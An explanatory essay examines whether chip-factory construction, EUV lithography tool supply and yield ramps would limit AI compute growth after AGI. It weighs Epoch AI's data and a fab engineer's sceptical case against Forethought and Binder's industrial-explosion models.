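# Chip factory and tool lead times as limits on compute growth after AGI

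## How AI chips are made and how fast AI compute is growing

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence. Companies need it to train a model and to run each copy, so more compute lets more AI workers run at once. Forecasts about the period after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work a person can do, therefore depend heavily on how fast the supply of compute can grow. Compute comes from chips, and years can pass between the decision to build a chip factory, or the machines used in it, and the first usable output. How tightly would these lead times limit growth once AI could do the engineering and planning itself?

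The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 is an AI chip from 2022 that now serves as a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The total roughly tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million date from that year. In an illustrative scenario where the world's AI compute grows a hundredfold from that base in two years, the total would reach two billion H100-equivalents. The industry would have to produce around 150 times its 2025 output over those two years.

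That arithmetic covers physical compute, meaning the chips. Some scenarios instead use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by gains in software efficiency. If better algorithms let each chip do ten times as much useful work, a tenfold increase in chips would give a hundredfold increase in effective compute, but factory lead times apply only to the increase in chips.

### From bare silicon to a working chip

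Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips. Designing one takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Designers target a particular process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as 5 nm or 3 nm, which is no longer a measured size. Most new AI chips use the newest nodes in volume production, known as the leading edge. Nearly all the designs go to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) for manufacturing. Huawei is the main exception because US export controls cut it off from TSMC. Its chips come from a separate chain of factories and made up about 6% of the 2025 total, by the count in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

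A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on wafers, which are discs of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Most layers go through a similar cycle. One machine deposits a thin film, and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, which works like a stencil for that layer's pattern. Developing the photoresist opens gaps in it, etching removes the material under the gaps, and a wash strips off the remaining photoresist. Between these cycles, other tools implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and clean away residue. The fab makes the transistors first, then the metal wiring above them.

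A leading-edge wafer goes through hundreds of steps over roughly three to five months, a period called the cycle time. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns, and older processes, known as mature nodes, don't use EUV.

A finished wafer carries dozens of AI processors, and the share that work is called the yield. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components estimates that testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks. Advanced packaging then joins the processor closely with its memory in a single unit. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of silicon wiring. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. The processor may consist of several chiplets, which are small chips designed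 to be joined in one package. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. Epoch AI assumes a lag of ten weeks from finished wafer to sale, with a range of eight to fourteen.

A chip can't ship until every part arrives, so the scarcest part limits production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was in shortest supply in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging lines through 2025, and the shortage shifted to memory. Leading-edge processor wafers limited production less in those years because AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for them.

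Finished chips go into servers, which go into racks in a data centre. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the largest AI supercomputers hold more than 100,000 chips and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. The building must also be ready, and a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

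The stages add up to roughly six to eleven months from bare wafer to working chip in a data centre, assuming the design, photomasks, fab and data centre already exist. Chips due to come online in the first six months after any decision are therefore already in production when it is made.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that about 15 million H100-equivalents drew more than 10 gigawatts for the chips alone. Cooling, networking and other overheads roughly double that, so a data centre drawing one gigawatt could run around 750,000 H100-equivalents with the mix of chips in use in 2025. Two billion H100-equivalents would need more than 1,000 gigawatts, even if two further years of progress halved the power per unit of compute. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated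 that the United States was adding about 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026.

### Stock, flow and capacity

Compute growth can refer to growth in the stock, the flow, or capacity. The stock is all the compute in existence at a given moment. The flow is the compute in the chips made over a period, usually a quarter or a year. Capacity is what the fabs and their tools could produce, which the industry normally measures in wafers per month. A new fab adds to capacity when it opens, but it adds to the flow only gradually, during the ramp, when its engineers raise yield and output to the planned level. The stock grows later still, as the extra chips accumulate. Lead times therefore affect capacity first and the stock later.

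Even the size of the stock is uncertain, because the figure of 20 million counts chips sold, and some of those were not yet installed at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at that point if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, but only 12 million if they take two. Retirements matter less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves them out on the grounds that AI hardware lasts several years and most of the stock is very young.

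The longest of the growth estimates comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production*, which puts the growth of total available computing capacity at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The flow kept much the same pace. Nvidia sold some 74,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2022, and all designers together sold around 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, which works out at 3.4 times a year. (The early number leaves out Google's chips, so the true rate is a little lower.)

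Growth was uneven over those years. Quarterly additions of compute rose about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The compute added in 2025 was 2.7 times that added in 2024. By November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that additions had grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI found them statistically insignificant and suggested that they may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026. A single designer's shipments can also grow very fast for a short time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the compute in Google's TPU chips shipped through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the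 rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

If annual sales of AI chips keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year from their 2025 level of 13 million H100-equivalents, the industry will sell about 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. The total stock would then reach roughly 137 million, about seven times its level at the end of 2025. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes around five years. The scenario requires it in two, which means growing by a factor of ten each year.

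The H100-equivalent is based on the peak number of 8-bit operations per second in each chip's specification, but real performance also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when compute measured in H100-equivalents grew 2.6 times. Growth in H100-equivalents can therefore understate growth in the number of AI workers the hardware could support. It is unclear whether hardware gains of that size can continue.

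The compute used by one company or one model can grow faster than the world's total. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the recent growth in chip sales, partly because developers train for longer and on more chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew around fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled. A company can outpace the world by taking a larger share of the existing supply, but the world's total can't grow that way.

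### Why compute can triple while wafer capacity grows by 14%

Fab capacity is growing much more slowly than the compute fabs produce, which nearly triples each year. SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment and materials suppliers, forecast that capacity at 7 nm and below would rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, or about 14% a year. Its earlier forecast for capacity at 5 nm and below was 13% growth in 2024 (SEMI (2024)).

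It can because wafer output is only one of the factors behind the flow of compute:

**compute made per year = leading-edge wafers per year × AI's share of those wafers × compute per wafer**

The rows below give a rough calculation for 2025. The first two are based on estimates in Epoch AI's component data, and the last is based on the growth of the stock. Compute per wafer is calculated by dividing the last row by the first two.

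| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm, all customers | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 1.53 |
| AI's share of those wafers | 7.1% | about 10% | 1.4 |
| Compute per wafer (H100-equivalents) | 28 | 35 | 1.25 |
| Compute sold (H100-equivalents) | 4.9 million | 13.3 million | 2.7 |

The wafer factor implies faster growth than the 14% capacity forecast, partly because the two measure different things. SEMI's forecast covers capacity across a wider range of nodes, while Epoch AI estimated actual shipments by dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer. With that method, a price rise would look like extra wafers, and SemiAnalysis has counted somewhat fewer wafers at 3 nm. Still, most of the gap is probably real. Worldwide output at 3 nm rose from about 80,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 to 445,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as a young process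 ramped up. Output at 5 nm also rose by about 40% from 2024 to 2025, presumably because existing lines ran fuller. Such gains come from fabs that companies had paid for years earlier and stop when the lines are full, so the 14% is the safer guide for longer projections.

The split between the other two factors, AI's share and compute per wafer, is less certain. Epoch AI's announcement of the same component data gives AI's share as about 11% across 2024 and 2025, with no sign of a rise. If the share stayed flat, compute per wafer must have grown by a factor of almost 1.8 instead of 1.25. A rising share is more likely, because Nvidia's portion alone grew from 5.4% to 7.4% in the detailed data.

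Compute per wafer also improves more slowly than performance per chip. Raw performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI, but some of that gain comes from putting more silicon into each package. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, are much faster than the H100 partly because each has two large processor dies instead of one, which take up about twice as much wafer area.

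Higher spending is the other common explanation for the growth in compute, and it belongs in a separate equation, seen from the buyer's side:

**compute bought per year = spending × compute per dollar**

Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year, and Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, which matches the measured growth in sales. The 2023 surge looks similar, with Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing rising from $11.3 billion in its fiscal year 2023 to $38.9 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales. Both equations describe the same chips, so multiplying spending by wafers would count them twice. Spending affects the factors in the first equation by letting AI companies outbid other customers for wafers and by paying for better designs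 and, eventually, fabs. Some spending also takes years to have an effect. Patel points out that part of Google's capital spending in 2026 is deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029.

Some of these factors can keep growing for longer than others. AI's share of wafers can't exceed 100%. If that share stopped rising while wafer output grew by 14% a year and compute per wafer by 25%, the amount of new AI compute produced each year would grow by a factor of only about 1.4 annually.

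In the hundredfold scenario, making two billion H100-equivalents, less the 20 million already sold, would take about 57 million wafers at the 2025 figure of 35 per wafer, or 40 million if better designs raise that figure to 50. In 2025, the world produced 3.8 million wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm for phones, PCs and AI chips combined. Because a wafer takes six to eleven months to become a working chip, only wafers started in the first 13 to 18 months would count. Over that window, fabs would have to start wafers at an average of seven to ten times the 2025 rate and use all of them for AI. Any new fab would have to be finished in time to contribute.

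## The view that factories and tools will keep growth slow

Some people accept that AGI could do all the engineering and planning for a chip factory but still expect chip production to grow at close to its present pace. They argue that most of the delay comes from physical work, which faster thinking does little to shorten.

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States has made this case in detail. The engineer estimates that an AI that does all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in capacity at 7 nm and below from the 14% that SEMI forecasts to between 16.8% and 18.2%. For chips of all kinds, growth would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1%. Both are relative increases of 20% to 30%, and the engineer expects no more than that even if capable humanoid robots arrived at the same time.

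### The engineer's argument

Fabs wait 12 to 18 months for ASML to deliver an EUV machine. Assembling one takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. AI could take over ASML's design and planning, but the company would still depend on specialised suppliers to grind optics and build components, and each supplier has its own production limits.

Once the tools are in place, engineers have to raise the yield. They run wafers through the whole process, trace the defects, change the settings and run more wafers. This has usually taken leading-edge fabs one to two years. AI could trace the defects much faster. But a change at step 50 may cause a fault at step 350, and no current model captures all these interactions. Some faults also appear only at full production volume. Each trial takes several months because the wafers have to go through every step.

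Other waits don't depend on analysis. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and some faults in new equipment show up only after it has run for weeks or months. The engineer estimates that construction takes 18 to 38 months, depending on the country, and thinks better scheduling would save three to six months.

Leading-edge fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repair, so the engineer estimates that perfectly reliable humanoid robots working inside them might add less than 1% to output. Fabs would test such robots for months before trusting them, because a robot that fitted the wrong seal in a $300 million machine could cause enormous losses. The supply of human technicians isn't the main limit, since training one takes between eight weeks and two years. Robots that build the fabs or make parts for the tools could matter much more than robots working inside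 fabs.

People who see limits to chip production disagree about labour. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt identify skilled people as the bottleneck and conclude that manufacturing capacity is unlikely to allow more than 10^36 operations of cumulative compute by 2034. AGI would ease a shortage of expertise more directly than a shortage of machines. Their ceiling is also far above current capacity. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform roughly 10^30 operations in a year, and even a hundredfold increase would stay far below the ceiling.

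### What would change the engineer's mind

The engineer lists five developments that would count against the conclusion, but sees no plausible route to any of them. The first is ASML going from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which would suggest that the obstacles are mostly organisational. The second is a simulation good enough to predict yield without running wafers. The third is concrete that reaches full strength in hours, which would show that apparently fixed times can be shortened. The fourth is a new patterning method that bypasses EUV and can itself scale quickly, which would make ASML's output irrelevant. The fifth is a historical precedent, perhaps from aerospace or pharmaceuticals, in which automation removed the need for physical trial and error.

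Three of the five are inventions, so the answer depends heavily on the kind of AI assumed. Software that does today's office work ten times faster might never produce them, but a superintelligent system, far better at research than any person, might. The engineer's estimate doesn't cover superintelligence.

The engineer says the 20–30% uplift is also a guess, but claims 70–80% confidence in the analysis of the bottlenecks. One of the essay's numbers allows a rough check. If AI cut six months from every fab project and the tools arrived early enough to match, capacity growing at 14% a year would be about 7% higher. That would raise average growth to around 16.5% over three years, close to the bottom of the engineer's range, but to only 14.7% over ten years, because the saving happens once. Growth stays higher only if the industry also builds more fabs each year and finds tools for them.

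The guess therefore looks reasonable for the two to three years it covers, but largely because that period is so short. The engineer estimates that a leading-edge fab takes two to four years to build, so most of the capacity that could open in the period would come from projects already under way when AGI arrived. The essay's question is about the next decade, and the disagreement is over the later years of that decade.

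The engineer also makes a mistake in the tool figures, giving ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. Only the yearly figure is plausible, because *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute*, an unsigned compilation, lists 48 shipped in 2025 and 64 to 67 projected for 2026.

Even if the wafer forecast is right, AI compute could grow faster than wafer output. If AI's share of wafers stayed fixed and compute per wafer rose 25% a year, the engineer's upper figure would raise growth in new AI compute from about 1.43 times a year to 1.48 times. AI's share could also rise. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video, reports that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, compared with about 90% of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

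### Longer waits for larger orders

The engineer also relies on Epoch AI's claim in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) had similarly argued that although anyone can rent a chip within minutes, a large enough order has to wait for new factories, and that multiplying the size of the industry could take more than a decade.

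Nvidia's growth since then suggests that large orders can sometimes get priority over others. The 2023 paper put Nvidia's production at very roughly 20,000 wafers a year. Nvidia used about 280,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's component estimates. TSMC could supply them from lines it had already built or planned, so Nvidia's output grew many times over without the whole industry having to grow as much.

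Epoch AI's version is a schedule for a single AI company. Its lead time is the time from planning a new model to deploying it, and its dollar figures are the company's investment in compute, not the price of a data centre or fab.

| Main constraint | Company's compute investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
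| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From $30 million to $300 billion is four tenfold steps, and the lead time rises by four to five years.

Epoch AI's forecast of slower growth depends on investors being cautious as well as on long lead times. In the forecast, uncertain returns lead investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then wait to see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next. The longer each stage takes, the later they get that evidence. Without this caution, a company could order a thousandfold increase all at once and still get all of it, though late. As an example of such caution, Epoch AI cites the disbelief that met Sam Altman,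 OpenAI's chief executive, when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

At the time, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and Epoch AI estimated that this was growing 2.2 times a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. With longer lead times, it would arrive around 2035, implying average growth of only 1.5 to 1.6 times a year. The size of the delay is uncertain, because most of the argument uses one year per tenfold increase, but according to a closing remark the true figure might be "4 months instead of 8 months". Training runs could also keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because companies could move compute from other uses.

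Epoch AI listed several ways it might be wrong. Better benchmarks could show investors what a model is worth before deployment. Builders can move faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. With substantial automation, robots could also speed up construction while AI improved the designs. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown and called this last possibility very speculative, but substantial automation is close to a starting assumption for the period after AGI.

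### The forecast against 2025 and 2026

So far the leading companies have sped up. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts growth in compute spending at three times a year for OpenAI and four times for Anthropic, both well above 2.2 times. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Worldwide growth in new compute has not clearly slowed since 2024.

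Building data centres has also taken less time than the table suggests. The largest now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The 2025 forecast put Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but in Epoch AI's later data it reaches 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

Investors were bolder than Epoch AI had forecast. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for an Anthropic building programme that the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders agreed to release the largest part, $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. The staging is less cautious than it looks, because each stage follows deliveries of hardware, which serves as collateral, and doesn't wait for proof that the previous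 batch earned a profit. Google and the chip supplier Broadcom also agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stopped, so the deals are weaker evidence that lenders would bet on an AI company alone.

Anthropic had been more careful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that it was spending somewhat less than some rivals, taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Caution could still return across the industry. The largest cloud companies were on course for nearly $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and Epoch AI expected such spending to exceed their operating cash flow by the end of the year.

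Growth in 2025 and 2026 hasn't yet tested the last row of the table, where a company's demand requires new fabs, but it may soon. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, and 12 gigawatts would cost about $456 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that demand had outstripped supply and that the company was speeding up its expansion (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October, TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028 (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). That is less than two years from announcement to first production, compared with Epoch AI's figure of four to five years, although planning probably began before the announcement and full output will come later.

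By May 2026 Epoch AI had a different reason to expect a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than total production. Sustaining fourfold growth would require AI capital spending to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also assumes that companies will take a larger share of existing chips. It estimates that building a fab takes three to five years, but concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates before 2030, provided investment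 continues.

AGI would probably weaken the investor-caution premise further, since a system that could do most paid cognitive work would leave much less doubt about returns. Investors could then fund many fabs at once instead of waiting for the results of each expansion. Lead times would still delay the first new output by years, but the growth that followed would depend on how many fabs the industry could build and equip in parallel. The argument for slow growth would then depend mostly on the engineer's point about tools, because fabs ordered at the same time would all need EUV machines from ASML.

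## The view that automated industry would shorten the lead times

ASML needs more trained people, specialised machines and parts suppliers to expand. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) considers a world where AI and robots could supply the labour, machines and parts, and also build more robots. Automated factories would then build more and better automated factories, and physical output would grow faster and faster. On this view, lead times are long today because the industry is short of labour and equipment, and a much larger industry could shorten them.

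The paper is a rough research note from Forethought, a research organisation. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later and move more slowly than an explosion in AI capabilities. Data on physical tasks costs more to collect, and even a perfect humanoid robot design would take years to reach production in the millions.

### From directed workers to robot factories

At first, people would still do the physical work while AI directed them. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems would advise each of them in real time and plan whole projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain. They attribute a factor of about 2 to bringing ordinary workers closer to the level of the best, about 3 to doing the same for firms, and another 2 to office workers moving into manual jobs after AI takes over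 their own work. These factors multiply to 12, which they round to ten.

Fabs would gain much less than that. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that metal and chemical plants already run around the clock, so better-instructed workers would add little to their output. The same is true of fabs. AI direction would help more on construction sites and in parts suppliers' workshops.

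Robots would then gradually replace the human workers. Factories full of different machines could make parts for one another and so reproduce as a system, without any single robot having to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of this stage by the time it takes to double the number of robots and similar machines. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. They estimate that the first doubling would take about one year with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour.

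Growth would speed up as robots became easier to make, since halving the cost of a robot doubles the rate at which a given stock can reproduce. The number of doublings of output needed to halve costs varies widely by industry. It is three for the economy as a whole and between one and ten for chemicals. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robot stock must double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. They also list Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in transistors, at only 0.2 doublings, but treat it as an outlier. It would be a poor guide to fabs because it tracks progress in transistors, not how fast factories are built.

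A hundredfold increase in robots would take about two years if the first doubling took a year and the growth rate then doubled after every doubling of the stock. It would take 4.7 years if the growth rate instead doubled after every three doublings of the stock, and 5.8 years if it doubled after every five. AI chip sales would grow a hundredfold in about five years at their recent pace, so much of Davidson and Hadshar's range is no faster than the present growth of AI compute.

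Davidson and Hadshar expect that nanotechnology will eventually arrive, meaning machines on a near-atomic scale that can build a wide range of structures. Smaller things can usually reproduce faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they suggest days or weeks as the limit on how fast robot populations could double. A commenter objected that evolution needn't have found the fastest design. One of the authors agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term, but added that fruit flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy, so the real limit could be faster or slower.

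The paper also examines whether energy would run out before robots got that fast. About 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10^14 humanoids, a billion times the number built so far, if each used as much energy as a human body. On the paper's more cautious assumption about learning, doubling times would fall to a few days by the time that many had been built. A billionfold expansion is far beyond a hundredfold increase in compute, so these limits have little bearing on the first years after AGI, for which the one-year starting figure matters much more.

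### The basis of the one-year figure

Davidson and Hadshar derive that figure in two ways. They put more weight on a comparison of what factories are worth with what they produce:

**doubling time in years = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year**

US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. (The appendix prints the ratio of capital to value added upside down and gives the amounts in billions instead of trillions, but the result is right.)

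Complex factories can take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of new capital. But automated factories could run day and night, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to outweigh the labour costs, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They conclude that the doubling time would be a year or less.

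A fab's figures already include the gain from running day and night. The ratio also measures money, so it depends on prices as well as production speed. A company with no competitors, such as ASML, can charge enough to add a lot of value with little capital, and the formula would make it look able to reproduce quickly.

The other method starts from a humanoid robot's earnings. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. However, that price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because manufacturers spread it over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in one year, which would make its annual cost ten times higher. Building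 factories within weeks would also be extremely expensive, and perhaps impossible with present technology.

These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it because they assume that half the cost of a robot is human office work, which AI would replace. But the appendix ends with a doubling time "on the order of a few years", and they don't explain why this differs from the main text.

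Both methods assume that all output goes into making more capital. One author noted in the comments that today's economy reinvests only about 20%, and at this rate each doubling would take five times as long. Very high returns would raise that share, but people would probably still want to consume some of the new wealth.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reached a similar figure with much more detailed data. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list each industry's equipment and buildings. From these, Binder calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if machines did all the work.

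*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of Binder's technical series, estimates that output would double every 1.2 years with factories staffed around the clock, after allowing for construction delays and costlier mining and energy. If people consume part of the output, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years. The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker support than it looks, because both analyses rely on US averages and Binder helped suggest Davidson and Hadshar's first method.

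Growth would not reach this pace immediately, either. Binder explains in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* that today's economy makes too few of the machines and metals that other industries need to expand. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

Even if wafer production doubled only once a year, it would grow much faster than the forecast 14% a year, at which doubling takes more than five years. If leading-edge wafer output doubled annually, AI's share stayed fixed and compute per wafer rose by 25% a year, new AI compute would grow 2.5-fold a year. That only matches the recent pace, but AI companies could sustain it without taking a growing share of wafers from phones and PCs.

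A hundredfold increase in total compute within two years would still be out of reach, because fabs would have to start wafers at an average of seven to ten times the initial rate over the 18 months after AGI arrived. If wafer output began doubling annually on the day of arrival, the average would be about 1.8 times the initial rate.

### The chip production loop

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) applies similar reasoning to chips. Robots would mine the raw materials, then build and run the fabs. The extra chips would train and run better AI systems, which would design better robots for building more fabs. Forethought expects this loop to start after AI has begun to speed up software and chip design, and to be slower than either of those at first, because a new fab takes years to build.

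Forethought puts the chance that the loop would accelerate without help from the other two at about 80%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, and if the larger stock also improves the technology a little, each doubling takes less time than the last. Scarcer raw materials could slow this down, but Forethought expects innovation to compensate, as it has in the past.

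The 80% is the probability that growth eventually accelerates, and it does not cover how fast growth starts. A loop that took four years to double the first time and three and a half the second would count as accelerating, but it would add little compute in the first few years after AGI.

Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth. Twenty million H100-equivalents draw roughly 27 gigawatts, including overheads, and 100,000 times that is 2,700 terawatts, a little over 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would allow a further nine orders of magnitude of growth. The hundredfold increase is only two orders of magnitude, so the physical ceiling wouldn't prevent it.

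In Forethought's gradual scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually reaches doubling times of months or less. In its rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and before the production loop has properly begun, the resulting AI finds ways to build fabs much faster. The early speed comes from inventions rather than a large stock of robots, and the Samsung engineer sees no plausible route to inventions of that kind.

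### Average industry and EUV machines

An economy can double every year even if output of its hardest-to-make products grows more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar note in a closing caveat that a type of capital with slower cost improvements and no good substitute could hold back growth. EUV optics are an obvious candidate. A reader of Forethought's podcast page *When will AI transform the physical world?* made a similar point, saying that tooling and supply chains have always been the bottleneck in manufacturing.

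Binder's tables cover far more industries, but they don't settle the question for leading-edge chips. In the fastest-growing version of the economy, electronics of all kinds account for 6.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, so a moderate error in the cost of advanced chips would barely change the total. The 2017 tables also predate the use of EUV machines in volume production.

*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* models fabs more directly, with their own commissioning delay and a 90-day wafer cycle. Binder assumes that AGI would shorten both by a factor of about three, but treats the slow rise in yield as a physical limit. In the model, the economy doubles every four to eight months once production methods are redesigned for cheap machine labour. The highest growth estimates rely partly on a return to older methods that use more labour and less equipment, such as those of a 1947 steel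 mill. Chips can't benefit in the same way, because the model always uses 2017 methods for robots and computing hardware, which earlier economies couldn't make.

The calculation also leaves out order backlogs, since they reflect the length of the queue rather than the time it takes to build the product. By that reasoning, most of the 12 to 18 months that fabs wait for an EUV machine would disappear in an economy with enough lithography capacity, leaving seven to nine months for assembly and installation. But an expansion after AGI would have to start from today's capacity, so the queue would remain until ASML and its suppliers had grown.

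Long construction times are less of an obstacle to sustained growth than they might seem. In one of Binder's tests, structures throughout the economy take effect two years after the spending on them and equipment takes effect after six months. Output still doubles in about 1.5 years. (Builders spend the money gradually, so a two-year delay in this sense corresponds to roughly four years of construction.)

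A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* raised the delays in opening mines, which take more than a decade to go from exploration to a feasibility study and over four more years to start production. One of its authors asked how much of the delay was due to bureaucracy, then replied that even a fixed three-year delay wouldn't limit doubling to once every three years. If robots doubled annually, they could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before.

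The same answer works well for the shell of a fab, because construction robots can work on almost any building, but less well for the tools inside. Eight times as many fabs would need roughly eight times as many EUV machines, and therefore many more finely polished mirrors. General-purpose robots could help make those mirrors only if they had enough specialised polishing and measuring equipment, which someone would also have to build.

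Another commenter, thinking of energy and raw materials, cited Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the overall speedup. An author answered that the estimate already accounts for obtaining energy and raw materials, because part of the world's capital would go into mining. That answer depends on mines and power plants reproducing their capital about as fast as factories do. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology, so the first estimate is probably too optimistic.

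Forethought accepts that robots could automate the final assembly of a fab sooner than the long chain of machines behind an EUV tool. But it expects that, in general, AI will automate the quicker steps first and the resulting progress will shorten the slower ones. It also says that slow steps often contribute only a small part of progress. That argument is about research on software and chip design, and it doesn't apply to production because leading-edge fabs can't leave out lithography.

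How much AI could shorten the slow steps depends partly on how much it learns from each attempt. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, a co-author suggested that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much as people do from each robot produced, and so reach a given doubling time with ten billion robots instead of 100 billion. Another commenter expected a larger and lasting advantage, arguing that modern engineers can build a working rope bridge at the first attempt, while earlier builders needed many failures.

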